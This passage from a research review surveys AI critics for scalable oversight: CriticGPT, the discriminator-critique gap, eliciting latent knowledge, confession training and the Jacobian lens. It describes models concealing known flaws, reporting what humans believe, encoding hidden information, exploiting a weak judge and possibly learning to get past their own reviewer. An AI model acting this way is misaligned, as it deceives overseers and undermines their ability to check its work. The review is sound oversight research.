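GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted flaws on average, so the developers found few others themselves. Tufano and colleagues think the reviews drew developers' attention away from the rest of the code. Developers who started from GPT-4's review commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for those who started from scratch. This is a serious problem if a model might hide information, because a critic that leaves out a flaw could make the supervisor less likely to find it. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after people have written their own.

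The developers who received the complete list usually reported every planted flaw. This suggests that the critic was the main weakness and that a better one could have helped. The researchers asked GPT-4 for a detailed review without training it as a critic, and newer models may do much better. The study was also small, and its statistical model is compatible with GPT-4's help either halving or doubling the odds of finding a planted flaw. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, from October 2026, still cites the result as a reason not to trust AI reviews too much.

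In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two larger trials with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. In an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people talking to a model had done better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those results and found that participants may have succeeded partly by answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest. That strategy would not work for supervising a model that knows more than its supervisor about everything, so they chose subjects that most participants knew little about.

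In the first trial by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each discussed four questions with a model that they knew was usually right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, so one argument always opposed the answer the model favoured, much as a critique would. These participants were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone was right 75% of the time. When the model was wrong, however, people who had read both arguments did significantly better. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result needs confirming, but these are the cases in which a supervisor most needs help.

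Their second trial gave people more time and let them check facts. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions after reading GPT-4's answer and spending about 20 minutes on web research. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to test its answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. For every wrong answer, experts had judged that at least one item on the list was likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. People perhaps did not benefit from that item because it was one among several. Both groups also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. A list of things to look up gives less help than a critique that names the flaw, so this trial is weaker evidence about critics than the experiment on code.

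Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) report a more positive result in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They gave graduates difficult exam questions in mathematics and English, with pairs of answers from Qwen2.5, a family of language models developed in China. Some participants also saw two model-written critiques of the answers.

| Exam and model | Correct without critiques | Correct with critiques |
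|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 53.1% | 56.3% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| English, smaller model | 59.4% | 67.2% |

All three changes are small improvements. If each exam had 64 questions, as in the study's other experiments, they amount to two, one and five more correct answers. Adding critiques of the critiques lowered accuracy slightly in all three cases.

The way a model presents its help also matters. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people given a persuasive explanation may defer to the assistant. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested ten kinds of assistance on people checking facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker handled the sentences it was confident about, and people handled the other 280 or so. On those, people working alone were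 right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%, so following its advice was often a mistake.

Showing people the fact-checker's verdict, reasoning or confidence made them rely on it too much. Showing only the search results and quotations it had found worked better, raising accuracy across all 1,918 sentences from 89.3% without help to 91.3%. But the benefit disappeared as people gained practice, and the more leading kinds of help then made them less accurate. Critiques necessarily include a judgement that something is wrong, so they carry some of the same risk, though they also give the supervisor a specific claim to check.

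Experts don't reliably catch an assistant's mistakes either. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that assesses teaching videos. When researchers planted errors in its assessments, experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct assessments. Experts who recognised an error often left their own rating unchanged. The 2022 experiment found no drop in the share of valid critiques when people had a model's help, but those people could check each critique against a short text.

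## Do assistance models report everything they know?

A supervisor can check only the critiques a critic writes. Saunders and colleagues therefore tested whether their model could say what was wrong with an answer when it could tell the answer was flawed. On summaries it often couldn't, and larger models did not seem to do better. OpenAI concluded that the models knew about some problems that they "can't or don't articulate".

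Here, a model "knows" something if it has information that affects its outputs. When a model doesn't report a flaw it knows about, the remedy depends on whether it could have explained the flaw. If it couldn't, it may need more training in explaining, or the flaw may have no explanation that a person could follow. If it could, it needs a stronger incentive to report the flaw.

### The discriminator-critique gap

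To compare how well their model wrote, judged and criticised answers, Saunders and colleagues drew two of its answers to the same question and chose between them in three ways:

- **Generator (G):** choose at random.
- **Discriminator (D):** choose the answer that the model rates as less likely to contain a flaw.
- **Critique (C):** have the model write a critique of each answer, and have a person judge whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is. Choose the answer with the less severe confirmed flaw.

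One measure of success is the win rate, which is how often the chosen answer beats one drawn at random from the same pair. The random draw is the chosen answer itself half the time, and this tie counts as half a win. Choosing at random therefore gives a win rate of 50%, and choosing perfectly gives 75%.

The discriminator-critique gap (CD gap) is the discriminator's win rate minus the win rate for critiques. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the discriminator favours the sound answer in 80 of 100 pairs, each with one sound answer and one flawed one. In 40 of the 100 pairs, the model writes a critique of the flawed answer that a person confirms, and people reject all its critiques of sound answers. The other 60 pairs have no confirmed critique, so the choice is random and is right about 30 times. The win rate for critiques is therefore about 70%, and the CD gap is about 10 percentage points.

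| Way of choosing | Sound answer chosen | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50 of 100 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% |
| By confirmed critiques | 70 of 100 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 60% |
| By the discriminator | 80 of 100 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 65% |

The CD gap is 5 percentage points. It doesn't measure how many flaws go unreported, because both methods sometimes choose correctly by luck. The two answers have to address the same question, since otherwise a discriminator could score well just by recognising which questions are hard.

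Choosing answers by discriminator or by critique beat choosing at random, except on tasks that a model could not do at all, so critiques carried some useful information about which answer was better. Saunders and colleagues consider closing the CD gap a more ambitious goal. If a model could explain why every poor answer was poor, people could readily notice misleading answers.

### Where the gap appeared

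The result depended on the task. In the artificial tasks, a program took the place of the person.

| Task | What a critique has to name | CD gap |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising one aspect of a text | Any flaw in the summary | Positive |
| 3-SAT (choosing true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds) | A part of the formula that does not hold | Positive |
| Adding six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
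| RACE (multiple-choice questions about a text) | A wrong answer and the right one | Negative |

The gap on summaries was about the same for models of every size. It may have shrunk with model size on most of the artificial tasks, but it tended to grow on RACE. The results give no reason to expect that larger models will close the gap in general.

A negative gap is more likely to mean that critiques get outside help than that a model can explain more than it can detect. Suppose the model is unsure whether a sum is wrong and writes that the fourth digit should be a 7. A program checks this claim and counts the answer as flawed only if the claim is true, so a bad guess does no harm. The discriminator has no such check and must rely on its own estimate. Saunders and colleagues suspected that the discriminator would come out ahead on these tasks too if the model had to judge its own critiques,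 but they didn't test this. Writing a critique may also help a model work out whether an answer is wrong, much as writing out the steps helps with arithmetic.

On summaries, critiques did worse than the discriminator, even with a person's help. Showing people eight critiques of each answer worked better than showing them only the one the model scored as most helpful, which worked better than showing them a single unselected critique. Even eight critiques seemed to fall short of the discriminator, so asking for too few critiques explains only part of the gap.

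The discriminator can also be right without having detected a flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognise a contractor's writing style and predict a flaw because that contractor's answers often have one. There would then be no detected flaw to describe in a critique.

The reference standard for summaries is another weak point because it came from people's judgements of which summary was better, and people miss flaws. The discriminator had learned from people's judgements, so it could score well by predicting which flaws they would notice. Neither writing style nor human error can explain the gap on 3-SAT, where a program decided what was correct. 3-SAT is therefore cleaner evidence that a model can detect a flaw without pointing to it, though it is very different from the tasks that supervisors need help with. For realistic tasks, Saunders and colleagues propose taking the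 reference judgements from experts and having people with less expertise judge the critiques.

### Judging answers by their critiques alone

The simplest form of debate has two steps, in which a model gives an answer and a critic replies. The judge accepts the answer only if the critique is not a good one. In another experiment, Saunders and colleagues tested how well this would work without a person, using the pairs of honest and deliberately misleading summaries from their experiment with people.

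Their largest model wrote critiques of both summaries and scored each critique for helpfulness. The summary whose best critique scored higher counted as the misleading one. Accuracy rose as the model wrote more critiques, but it stayed below the discriminator's and seemed to be levelling off. On this task, then, a simple version of debate would probably give a worse training signal than ordinary RLHF.

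Saunders and colleagues give two reasons not to generalise from this. First, the helpfulness score may have favoured petty critiques over serious ones, so a correct complaint about the wording of an honest summary could score higher than a vaguer complaint about a real deception. A model trained to score severity might do better. Second, the summaries were easy enough that raters' mistakes may have been mostly random lapses of attention rather than the shared blind spots that critiques are meant to overcome.

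Another result suggests caution about optimising against critiques, even when people check them. Saunders and colleagues used confirmed critiques to choose the best of several answers. Choosing from four answers worked better than choosing from two, but choosing from eight may have worked worse than choosing from four, though the data were noisy. If the effect is real, one explanation is that a larger set contains more answers whose flaws the critic fails to mention.

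### Eliciting latent knowledge

The model in these experiments learned by imitating people, and nothing in its training rewarded it for withholding information. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how training on human judgements could produce a model that reports what people would believe instead of what it knows. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses internally but doesn't state.

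"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI system that controls the many sensors and mechanisms of a vault protecting a diamond. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a possible plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show if the system carries it out. People can't follow the complicated plans, but they can watch the predicted video and say whether the diamond looks safe. The system then looks for plans that lead to videos people approve of. One such plan might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera.

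To predict that video correctly, the predictor must take the picture into account, so in some sense it "knows" that the camera no longer shows the room. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest adding a reporter, a part that has access to the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train the reporter on simple cases where they are confident of the answer, in the hope that it will also answer accurately in cases they can't judge.

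But at least two reporters would do equally well in training. A "direct translator" converts what the predictor has computed into terms that people use. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video and reports that.

| What happened | What people would believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stayed in place | It is still there | Still there | Still there |
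| A thief took it in full view | It is gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief took it behind a faked image | It is still there | Gone | Still there |

Training data can include cases like those in the first two rows but not the third, because people would label such cases wrongly. If one did get into the data, its wrong label would favour the human simulator.

The same ambiguity affects a critic that learns from people's judgements of its critiques. It could learn to report the flaws it detects or the flaws people will accept. Both lead to the same reports until the critic detects a flaw that people would reject as false or could not confirm.

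### Proposed remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues structure their research as a kind of game in which one player proposes a training method and the other describes a situation where it could produce a bad reporter. The situation has to be possible but need not be likely, because they want a method that works however the predictor represents the world.

Better training data is the obvious first step, but it would not fully solve the problem. A person could operate the vault, secretly tamper with the camera and then label the result. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who thinks of only three others will be fooled, and so will a reporter that copies the observer. But a reporter that checks for all hundred weaknesses, as a very thorough person would, could pass this test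 and still miss an attack based on a physical effect in the camera's electronics that no person understands.

AI assistance could help people to understand more, but Christiano and colleagues find a counterexample even when they assume that debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling all work as intended. Training a model to predict something may take much less compute than training one that can also explain it. For example, a model might predict how proteins fold with a fraction of the compute needed for a model that could tell people why a particular protein folds as it does. If developers can use only about as much compute for assistance as for the predictor, people may end up with only part of what the predictor has learned. A reporter could then simulate these better-informed people and leave out the rest.

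This is a serious problem for the plan to train "equally smart" assistance models. An assistant that costs as much to train as the supervised model may match its performance without being able to explain everything behind it.

Other remedies change what training rewards so that it favours the direct translator even when both reporters give the same answers. The first three in the table below come from Christiano and colleagues. The next three come from a competition in early 2022 that drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, described in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. The last comes from *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*.

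| Remedy | Why it might work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise complicated reporters | Translating a few concepts should be simpler than copying a person's whole understanding of the world | If the predictor represents the world in enough detail, translation becomes the more complicated task |
| Penalise reporters that wait for the end of the predictor's computation | The predictor works out the theft before it works out the video | If a thief disables the camera before deciding whether to steal, what people will believe is settled before what will happen |
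| Look for inconsistent answers across similar cases | A human simulator reports tampering only when people could see it | The reporter can learn to give answers that look consistent |
| Reward answers that vary with the state of the world | A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same | The reporter can vary its answers arbitrarily |
| Reward answers that help another AI with a task | Accurate descriptions should be useful | The reporter can pass on information in code, through its wording or its answers to questions people can't check |
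| Penalise abrupt changes in the answer | A thief who is slightly faster shouldn't turn "gone" into "still there" | A small internal change can mean a large real one, like adding "not" to a sentence |
| Hide information about people from the model | It would find people's beliefs harder to predict | The training answers themselves reveal how people see the world |

Prizes went to proposals that withstood the counterexamples published up to then, and the Alignment Research Center found new counterexamples to the winning proposals. Some of these counterexamples need stronger assumptions than others. One has the reporter pass on information in code, which is easy if it can choose its own wording. This is much harder if it may answer only "yes" or "no" and has to keep its answers consistent, though it could still encode information in its answers about details that nobody can observe.

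The counterexamples show only that a training method could fail. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones accurately, since translating what the predictor has already worked out may be the most natural solution. They also report that Christiano saw perhaps a 50% chance that some solution works even in the worst case. None of this shows how often real critics behave like human simulators, but it does mean that a critic's good record on flaws people can confirm is weak evidence of how it handles flaws they can't.

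### Training models to confess

More recent work tries to get accurate reports from existing models, without guaranteeing accuracy in the worst case. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward a supervised model for reporting its own faults. After answering a user, the model receives a further instruction to write a "confession". In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.

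A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward it got by cheating and get more by admitting it. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026, quoted in Willison, 2026) compare the method to an "anonymous tip line" on which the model can turn itself in, and hypothesize that it will make confessions as honest as possible.

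In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put a word count after each sentence to make the letter look correct, but it labelled the 11-word opening sentence "(12)". In its confession, the model wrote that it had tried to follow the instruction and failed.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke its instructions and didn't confess was 4.4%. From OpenAI's definition, this seems to be a share of all responses, not just of those that broke instructions. If the model had broken its instructions in 22% of responses, for example, it would have concealed or overlooked one violation in five.

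OpenAI also trained the model with a weak judge that it could fool. The model learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses in its main answers, which scored better with the weak judge and worse with a stronger one. Its confessions became more accurate, although an equally weak judge graded them, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that a true account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a consistent false one. The training therefore did not need reliable labels of which answers broke the rules.

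This is encouraging evidence against the worry that a model will learn to report only what its judge already believes. But OpenAI needed an evaluator that could recognise the violations to measure accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether confessions stay accurate when no available evaluator can recognise them.

Confessions leave out mistakes the model doesn't recognise. OpenAI found that when a model failed to confess a violation, it was almost always because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. This suggests that deliberate concealment was rare, but a supervisor still doesn't learn of the mistake. Confessions also mainly cover how well a model followed its instructions, which is only part of what a supervisor may need to know. Developers could perhaps extend the method to critics by asking them after each review which flaws they had left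 out.

Separating the two rewards means that training no longer penalises a model for confessing. But a model with a hidden aim could still have a reason to conceal it, because an honest confession would earn a reward but put the aim at risk. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, limited in computation and data, and says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it.

### Reading what a model is ready to say

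In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) read the model's internal activations instead of relying on its own report. They look for concepts that the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. The "global workspace" in the title refers to a neuroscience theory in which a small part of the brain's activity becomes available to many processes at once, including speech and deliberate reasoning.

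A language model processes text in layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, the activation, at every position in the text, and the activation in the final layer determines which token (a word or part of one) comes next. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to an activation in an earlier layer, h, would affect the final activations at the same position and all later ones. They then averaged this effect over positions and over a thousand prompts:

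J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h)

The Jacobian lens reads an activation by multiplying it by J and applying the model's usual output step. The result is a ranking of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging over many contexts picks out concepts the model could talk about if the occasion arose, rather than words it happens to be about to use. The technique is named after the Jacobian, the mathematical term for a matrix of derivatives such as J.

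When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five. The lens also showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer. In other cases, the lens showed that the model had noticed a bug in code it was reading, or had recognised a set of search results as a prompt injection, which is text planted to make a model follow someone else's instructions. Gurnee and colleagues also found traces of hidden aims in models that researchers had trained to misbehave. The lens might likewise reveal that a critic had noticed a flaw and left it out of its critique.

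Another of their experiments suggests that training a model to report something can change what it does when nobody asks for a report. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in conversations that nobody interrupted. Most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the related concepts from its activations. Training a critic to explain flaws might therefore also affect how it looks for them, though the experiment didn't test this.

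The lens gives only single words. If "bug" ranks highly, the supervisor still doesn't know which line is wrong or whether the model is right. Each word must also be a single token, so the basic method misses many concepts that take several tokens to express. The readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly uninterpretable.

The lens can't read most of what a model represents. According to Anthropic, the part it can read plays little role in speaking fluently, using correct grammar or recalling simple facts. When researchers prevented Claude from using that part, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more advanced reasoning abilities. A model might therefore recall a fact and rely on it in an answer without the lens showing it. The lens is better suited to flaws that a model could state but doesn't than to flaws that it can't put into words, and the CD gap may include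 both.

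## How can a critic be trained to find flaws that its trainers would miss?

Trainers can't label a security vulnerability that nobody has discovered, but they may be able to confirm it once a critic describes it. Saunders and colleagues suggested that a helpfulness score like the one their model gave its critiques could help train a critic to find such vulnerabilities, though they marked this argument as "highly speculative". If people have confirmed critiques of many known vulnerabilities, a critique of a new one could also score highly, and training could then make such critiques more common.

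A reward can only reinforce something the model already does occasionally, so the critic must sometimes write critiques that point out flaws its trainers would miss before it can be trained to do so more often. Unlike the imitation used in 2022, reinforcement learning lets the critic try many critiques and be rewarded for any that hold up.

Trainers also need to notice when the critic leaves something out, which they can do if the flaw is a planted one.

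### Planting bugs to train CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT with much the same RLHF method OpenAI used for ChatGPT, except that people rated critiques instead of answers. Most of the training data came from code with planted bugs.

1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had found it in a code review.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the altered code and checks that it misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. If it doesn't, the contractor is supposed to plant a trickier bug, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule.
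3. The same contractor compares four critiques of the altered code. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth is the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rates each critique on whether it mentions the planted bug, misses other serious problems, or includes trivial or invented ones, and then gives it an overall rating.
4. Developers fit a reward model to the overall ratings and train the critic against it.
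5. When the critic is in use, a search procedure generates several critiques of each answer and selects one.

In one example, ChatGPT wrote `[[] for _ in range(n)]` to make a list of n separate empty lists. The contractor changed this to `[[]] * n`, which looks equivalent but repeats a single list n times, so adding an item to one adds it to all of them.

The rule in step 2 made the bugs noticeably harder for both the research team and critics to find. The researchers also twice replaced the critic that contractors had to fool. Contractors tried to fool ChatGPT for much of the data and an early CriticGPT for much of the rest.

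A contractor who plants a bug knows where it is, so trainers can reward the critic for finding it even if most of them would have missed it. However, planted bugs are limited to those that a person can think of.

### Trading coverage against false alarms

A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include false or trivial ones. The search in step 5 lets developers adjust this balance without retraining the critic.

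Each comment in a critique starts with a quotation from the code. The search makes the critic begin a quotation, samples four continuations and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then makes the critic begin another quotation after each of those two, and so on for four rounds. This produces 28 critiques, and the search selects the one with the highest total of

reward model's score + bonus × number of quotations

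Suppose a critique with two quotations scores 1.0 and one with five scores 0.7. With a bonus of 0.05 per quotation, the totals are 1.10 and 0.95, so the search picks the shorter critique. With a bonus of 0.2, the totals are 1.4 and 1.7, so it picks the longer one.

McAleese and colleagues tried four bonuses, which gave critiques averaging two to five quotations, and mostly used the one that averaged four. They don't know which balance would produce the best ratings for training ChatGPT. Finding out would have meant collecting a separate set of ratings for each bonus, which was too expensive.

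### What CriticGPT found

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones in 63% of cases when ChatGPT had made the errors itself, and in more than 80% of cases on code with planted bugs. The 63% figure is weak evidence about flaws that people miss, because a human rater had already caught every error in that test.

The planted bugs are better evidence, since CriticGPT caught many more of them than contractors who didn't know where the bugs were. The "flawless" ChatGPT answers from the first section are also better evidence, because CriticGPT flagged serious problems in some of them that reviewers then confirmed. Most of those answers did not involve code, so what CriticGPT learned from planted bugs also helped it find some natural errors in other kinds of work.

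The human reviewers were experienced, but McAleese and colleagues don't claim they were the best available. The reviewers made fewer comments than the models and sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library.

In another test, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments but seldom added any. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, though still more than people working without it. The contractors therefore helped mainly by removing false alarms.

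McAleese and colleagues also trained discriminators to tell whether someone had planted a bug in code. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. This result supports the idea that a critic can find flaws that a discriminator misses. It doesn't fully test the argument about unknown vulnerabilities, though, because the discriminators had learned from correct labels.

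Critiques did not significantly help contractors tell correct programs from incorrect ones on difficult competition problems. Contractors saw one of each and had 20 minutes to choose, without running either. The researchers had sampled ChatGPT many times to get correct programs, but they used only one critique per program, from an early critic without the search procedure. They suspect that this gave the critic too little computation to find the bugs. If so, a critic as capable as the supervised model may still miss flaws when the supervised model gets many more attempts.

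### Why training without planted bugs did worse

Critics that learned only from critiques of unaltered code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. This result comes from evaluations by GPT-4, because the researchers thought these critics were too weak to justify a human evaluation.

McAleese and colleagues think the cause was disagreement among contractors. When two critiques of an ordinary answer report different problems, a contractor may not be able to tell which problem is real, or whether there is a worse one that neither mentions. The contractor may then choose based on style, and a reward model trained on such choices learns little about finding bugs. When a bug has been planted, the contractor can check whether each critique mentions it, and contractors agreed with one another much more often. Planting a bug also ensures that the code has a serious flaw to find, whereas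 many ordinary answers have none.

The disadvantage is that planted bugs were more severe on average and harder to spot than a model's own mistakes. Without the search procedure, CriticGPT also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A critic trained on planted bugs can therefore miss some of the same flaws as its trainers, because they plant only the kinds of bug they think of.

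### When a critic gains by staying silent

Penalising false alarms also affects which true flaws a critic reports. Suppose that a critic earns +1 when the supervisor confirms a flaw, −3 when the supervisor rejects it, and 0 for saying nothing. If q is the probability of confirmation, the expected reward for reporting the flaw is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−3) = 4q − 3

This is positive only if q is above 75%, so a critic trained to maximise this reward will leave out any flaw that the supervisor has less than a 75% chance of confirming. But the probability that a supervisor confirms a flaw can differ from the probability that the flaw is real, as this invented example shows.

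| Possible critique | Probability it is true | Confirmed if true | Confirmed if false | Overall chance of confirmation | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program doesn't check for empty input | 80% | 95% | 30% | 82% | +0.28 |
| Two processes occasionally overwrite each other's data | 95% | 60% | 10% | 57.5% | −0.70 |

The second flaw is more likely to be real, but the critic reports only the first. The critic gets the same reward whether the supervisor rejected a false claim or failed to understand a true one, so training discourages both kinds of claim.

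Reducing the penalty from 3 to 1 would lower the threshold to 50%, so the critic would report both flaws but also raise more false alarms. Trainers could instead make flaws easier to confirm, for example by letting the critic include a test that makes the program fail.

Planted flaws help because trainers can penalise the critic for missing them. If missing a planted flaw loses the critic 2 points, and q is now the probability that it has correctly identified that flaw, staying silent scores −2q on average. Reporting the flaw scores 4q − 3 on average, which is better whenever q is above 50%. Trainers can also check the critique against their own record of the flaw, even if an ordinary supervisor couldn't have confirmed it. But they can do this only for flaws they know about.

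### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI made a similar calculation when it trained a critic to review code for working programmers. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the value of a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If a correct comment gains 1 point, a false alarm loses 3 and checking any comment loses 0.2, the reviewer should comment only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. Because the formula uses the probability that the comment is correct, it doesn't penalise a true comment for being hard to confirm, apart from the points lost for checking. Developers still need a way to decide which comments were correct.

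OpenAI let the reviewer miss some real problems so that it would raise fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues argue that programmers will ignore a reviewer that wastes their time. For the automated checks used to train code-writing models, OpenAI accepts more false alarms to catch more mistakes. Those checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer in everyday use often has to infer what the programmer intended.

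CriticGPT saw only a question and a fairly short answer. The newer reviewer can search all of a project's code and run it, which helped it find more serious problems with fewer false alarms. By October 2025, it was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Programmers use it to check code before they accept it, rather than to help people rate answers for training.

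At OpenAI, programmers change their code in response to about 53% of the reviewer's comments. For changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the figure is 46%. Codex and the reviewer are the same underlying model, so Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that Codex is learning to get past its own checks. They think the two figures are similar enough to suggest that Codex isn't learning to do this.

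But these figures cover only problems that the reviewer reported, so neither would have to change if Codex learned to write flaws that the reviewer never noticed. In another test, the researchers gave the reviewer less computation and measured how many known problems it still found. Its performance fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people. People had already confirmed every problem in that test, so it couldn't measure how often the reviewer and the programmers both missed something.

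### Training a model to plant the errors

McAleese and colleagues suggested having models plant bugs, which might produce errors closer to the ones models make themselves. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this in mathematics, with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model playing against each other. One copy, the "sneaky generator", rewrites a correct step of a solution to contain an error. The other, the critic, reads the solution up to and including that step and judges whether the step is correct. If the critic catches the error, it earns +1 and the generator earns −1; otherwise the rewards are reversed.

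The generator could cheat by making a harmless change. To prevent this, another model completes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The change counts as an error only if at least 75% of the completions from the original step reach the right answer and none of those from the altered step do. Otherwise the generator loses. The critic also has to judge correct steps, so it can't win by objecting to everything.

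Training penalizes this critic equally for missing an error and for raising a false alarm, so it gains nothing by not reporting an error it rates as more likely than not. Two rounds of training raised its accuracy from 70.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematical solutions in which people marked the errors. The gain shows that practice on planted errors can help with errors the generator didn't write, but because people supplied the benchmark's labels, it doesn't show that the critic found errors people would have missed.

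Chen and colleagues found that the critic improved more when it and the generator were evenly matched. The first generator was too weak, and training both models at the same pace left it further behind, so in the second round they had the improved generator play against the original critic.

Self-play reduces the need for people to think of errors, but it doesn't remove human influence. The generator learned its first errors from a human-labeled dataset, and it starts each error by choosing one of five types that the researchers defined. The test for a real error also excludes some important ones. For example, an unjustified step would count as harmless if it still led to the right answer.

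### Rewarding critiques that lead to corrections

Another approach judges a critique by whether it helps a model correct its answer. *RL4F* (2023) describes an early version, in which GPT-3 stayed fixed and a critic learned from how its critiques affected GPT-3's corrected outputs. This let the researchers use ordinary task data, which is easier to get than human-written critiques.

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CTRL, a method for training a critic on programming problems. A model writes a program, the critic comments on it, and the model revises it. The critic receives a reward of 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. Training compares several critiques of the same program and favours those that led to better results. Nobody has to label the critiques or know in advance what is wrong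 with the program.

On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the model solved 7.9% of problems on its first attempt. It solved 8.4% with critiques from an untrained copy of itself and 11.8% with critiques from the trained critic. Five rounds of criticism and revision raised this to 16.2%. Reinforcement learning also reduced the share of problems on which the critic's advice turned a correct program into a wrong one, from 3.0% to 0.9%. The trained critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger model than the one it had trained with.

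This rewards a critic more directly for finding bugs that its trainers would miss, because the tests can confirm a correction that no person understands. But the critique may not explain anything to a person. The critic could earn the reward without identifying the bug, by telling the model to start again with a different algorithm. CTRL's critiques led to much larger changes than the untrained model's, with an average similarity between the old and new programs of 0.31 instead of 0.48. Some programs do need rewriting, but larger changes make it harder to tell whether the critic found the original problem.

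The reward also depends on the tests. If a program passes them all but has a bug they don't cover, a critic earns no extra reward for pointing out the bug, and it loses the reward if the revision then fails a test.

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that rewarding a critic only for corrections can make it too cautious or too quick to object. The study compared three rewards on mathematics problems with known answers.

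| What earned a reward | Effect on the critic |
|---|---|
| A correct revised answer | It spoiled fewer correct answers but did little to fix wrong ones |
| An improvement from the original answer to the revised one | The same |
| Mainly fixing a wrong answer, with a small reward for keeping a correct one | It fixed more wrong answers but still spoiled too many correct ones |

Each type of reward made the critic better at recognising either correct answers or incorrect ones, but worse at recognising the other. Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. First they rewarded the critic only for judging correctly whether the answer was right. Then they rewarded it for corrections as well, but kept a smaller reward for accurate judgements.

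On MATH, a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model was right 45.7% of the time without a critic. A critic trained by the CTRL method raised this to 53.9%, and the two-stage method raised it to 58.4%. The two-stage critic judged 85.2% of answers correctly, compared with 71.4% for the CTRL critic. The benefit was smaller on AQuA, a multiple-choice dataset, where accuracy rose from 63.4% without a critic to 65.8%.

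*ReCrit* (2026) reports a similar problem in scientific reasoning. Rewarding only the final solution improved accuracy by just 0.2 points, because critiques repaired 3.9% of solutions and damaged 3.7%. The researchers then based the reward on whether the criticism repaired a solution, kept it correct, damaged it or left it wrong. After they also adjusted how much each outcome counted and gave more weight to the criticism stage, critiques repaired 8.1% of solutions and damaged 1.7%. A supervisor would also benefit from knowing how a final score came about, since a critic that finds many flaws and invents almost as many could look harmless on average.

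### Checking the reasons behind a verdict

A critic can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, met this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* when they trained a model, called a verifier, to check mathematical proofs. The verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof and scores it. A complete proof gets 1, one with minor errors gets 0.5, and one with a fatal flaw gets 0. At first, the verifier's reward depended on how close its score was to an expert's.

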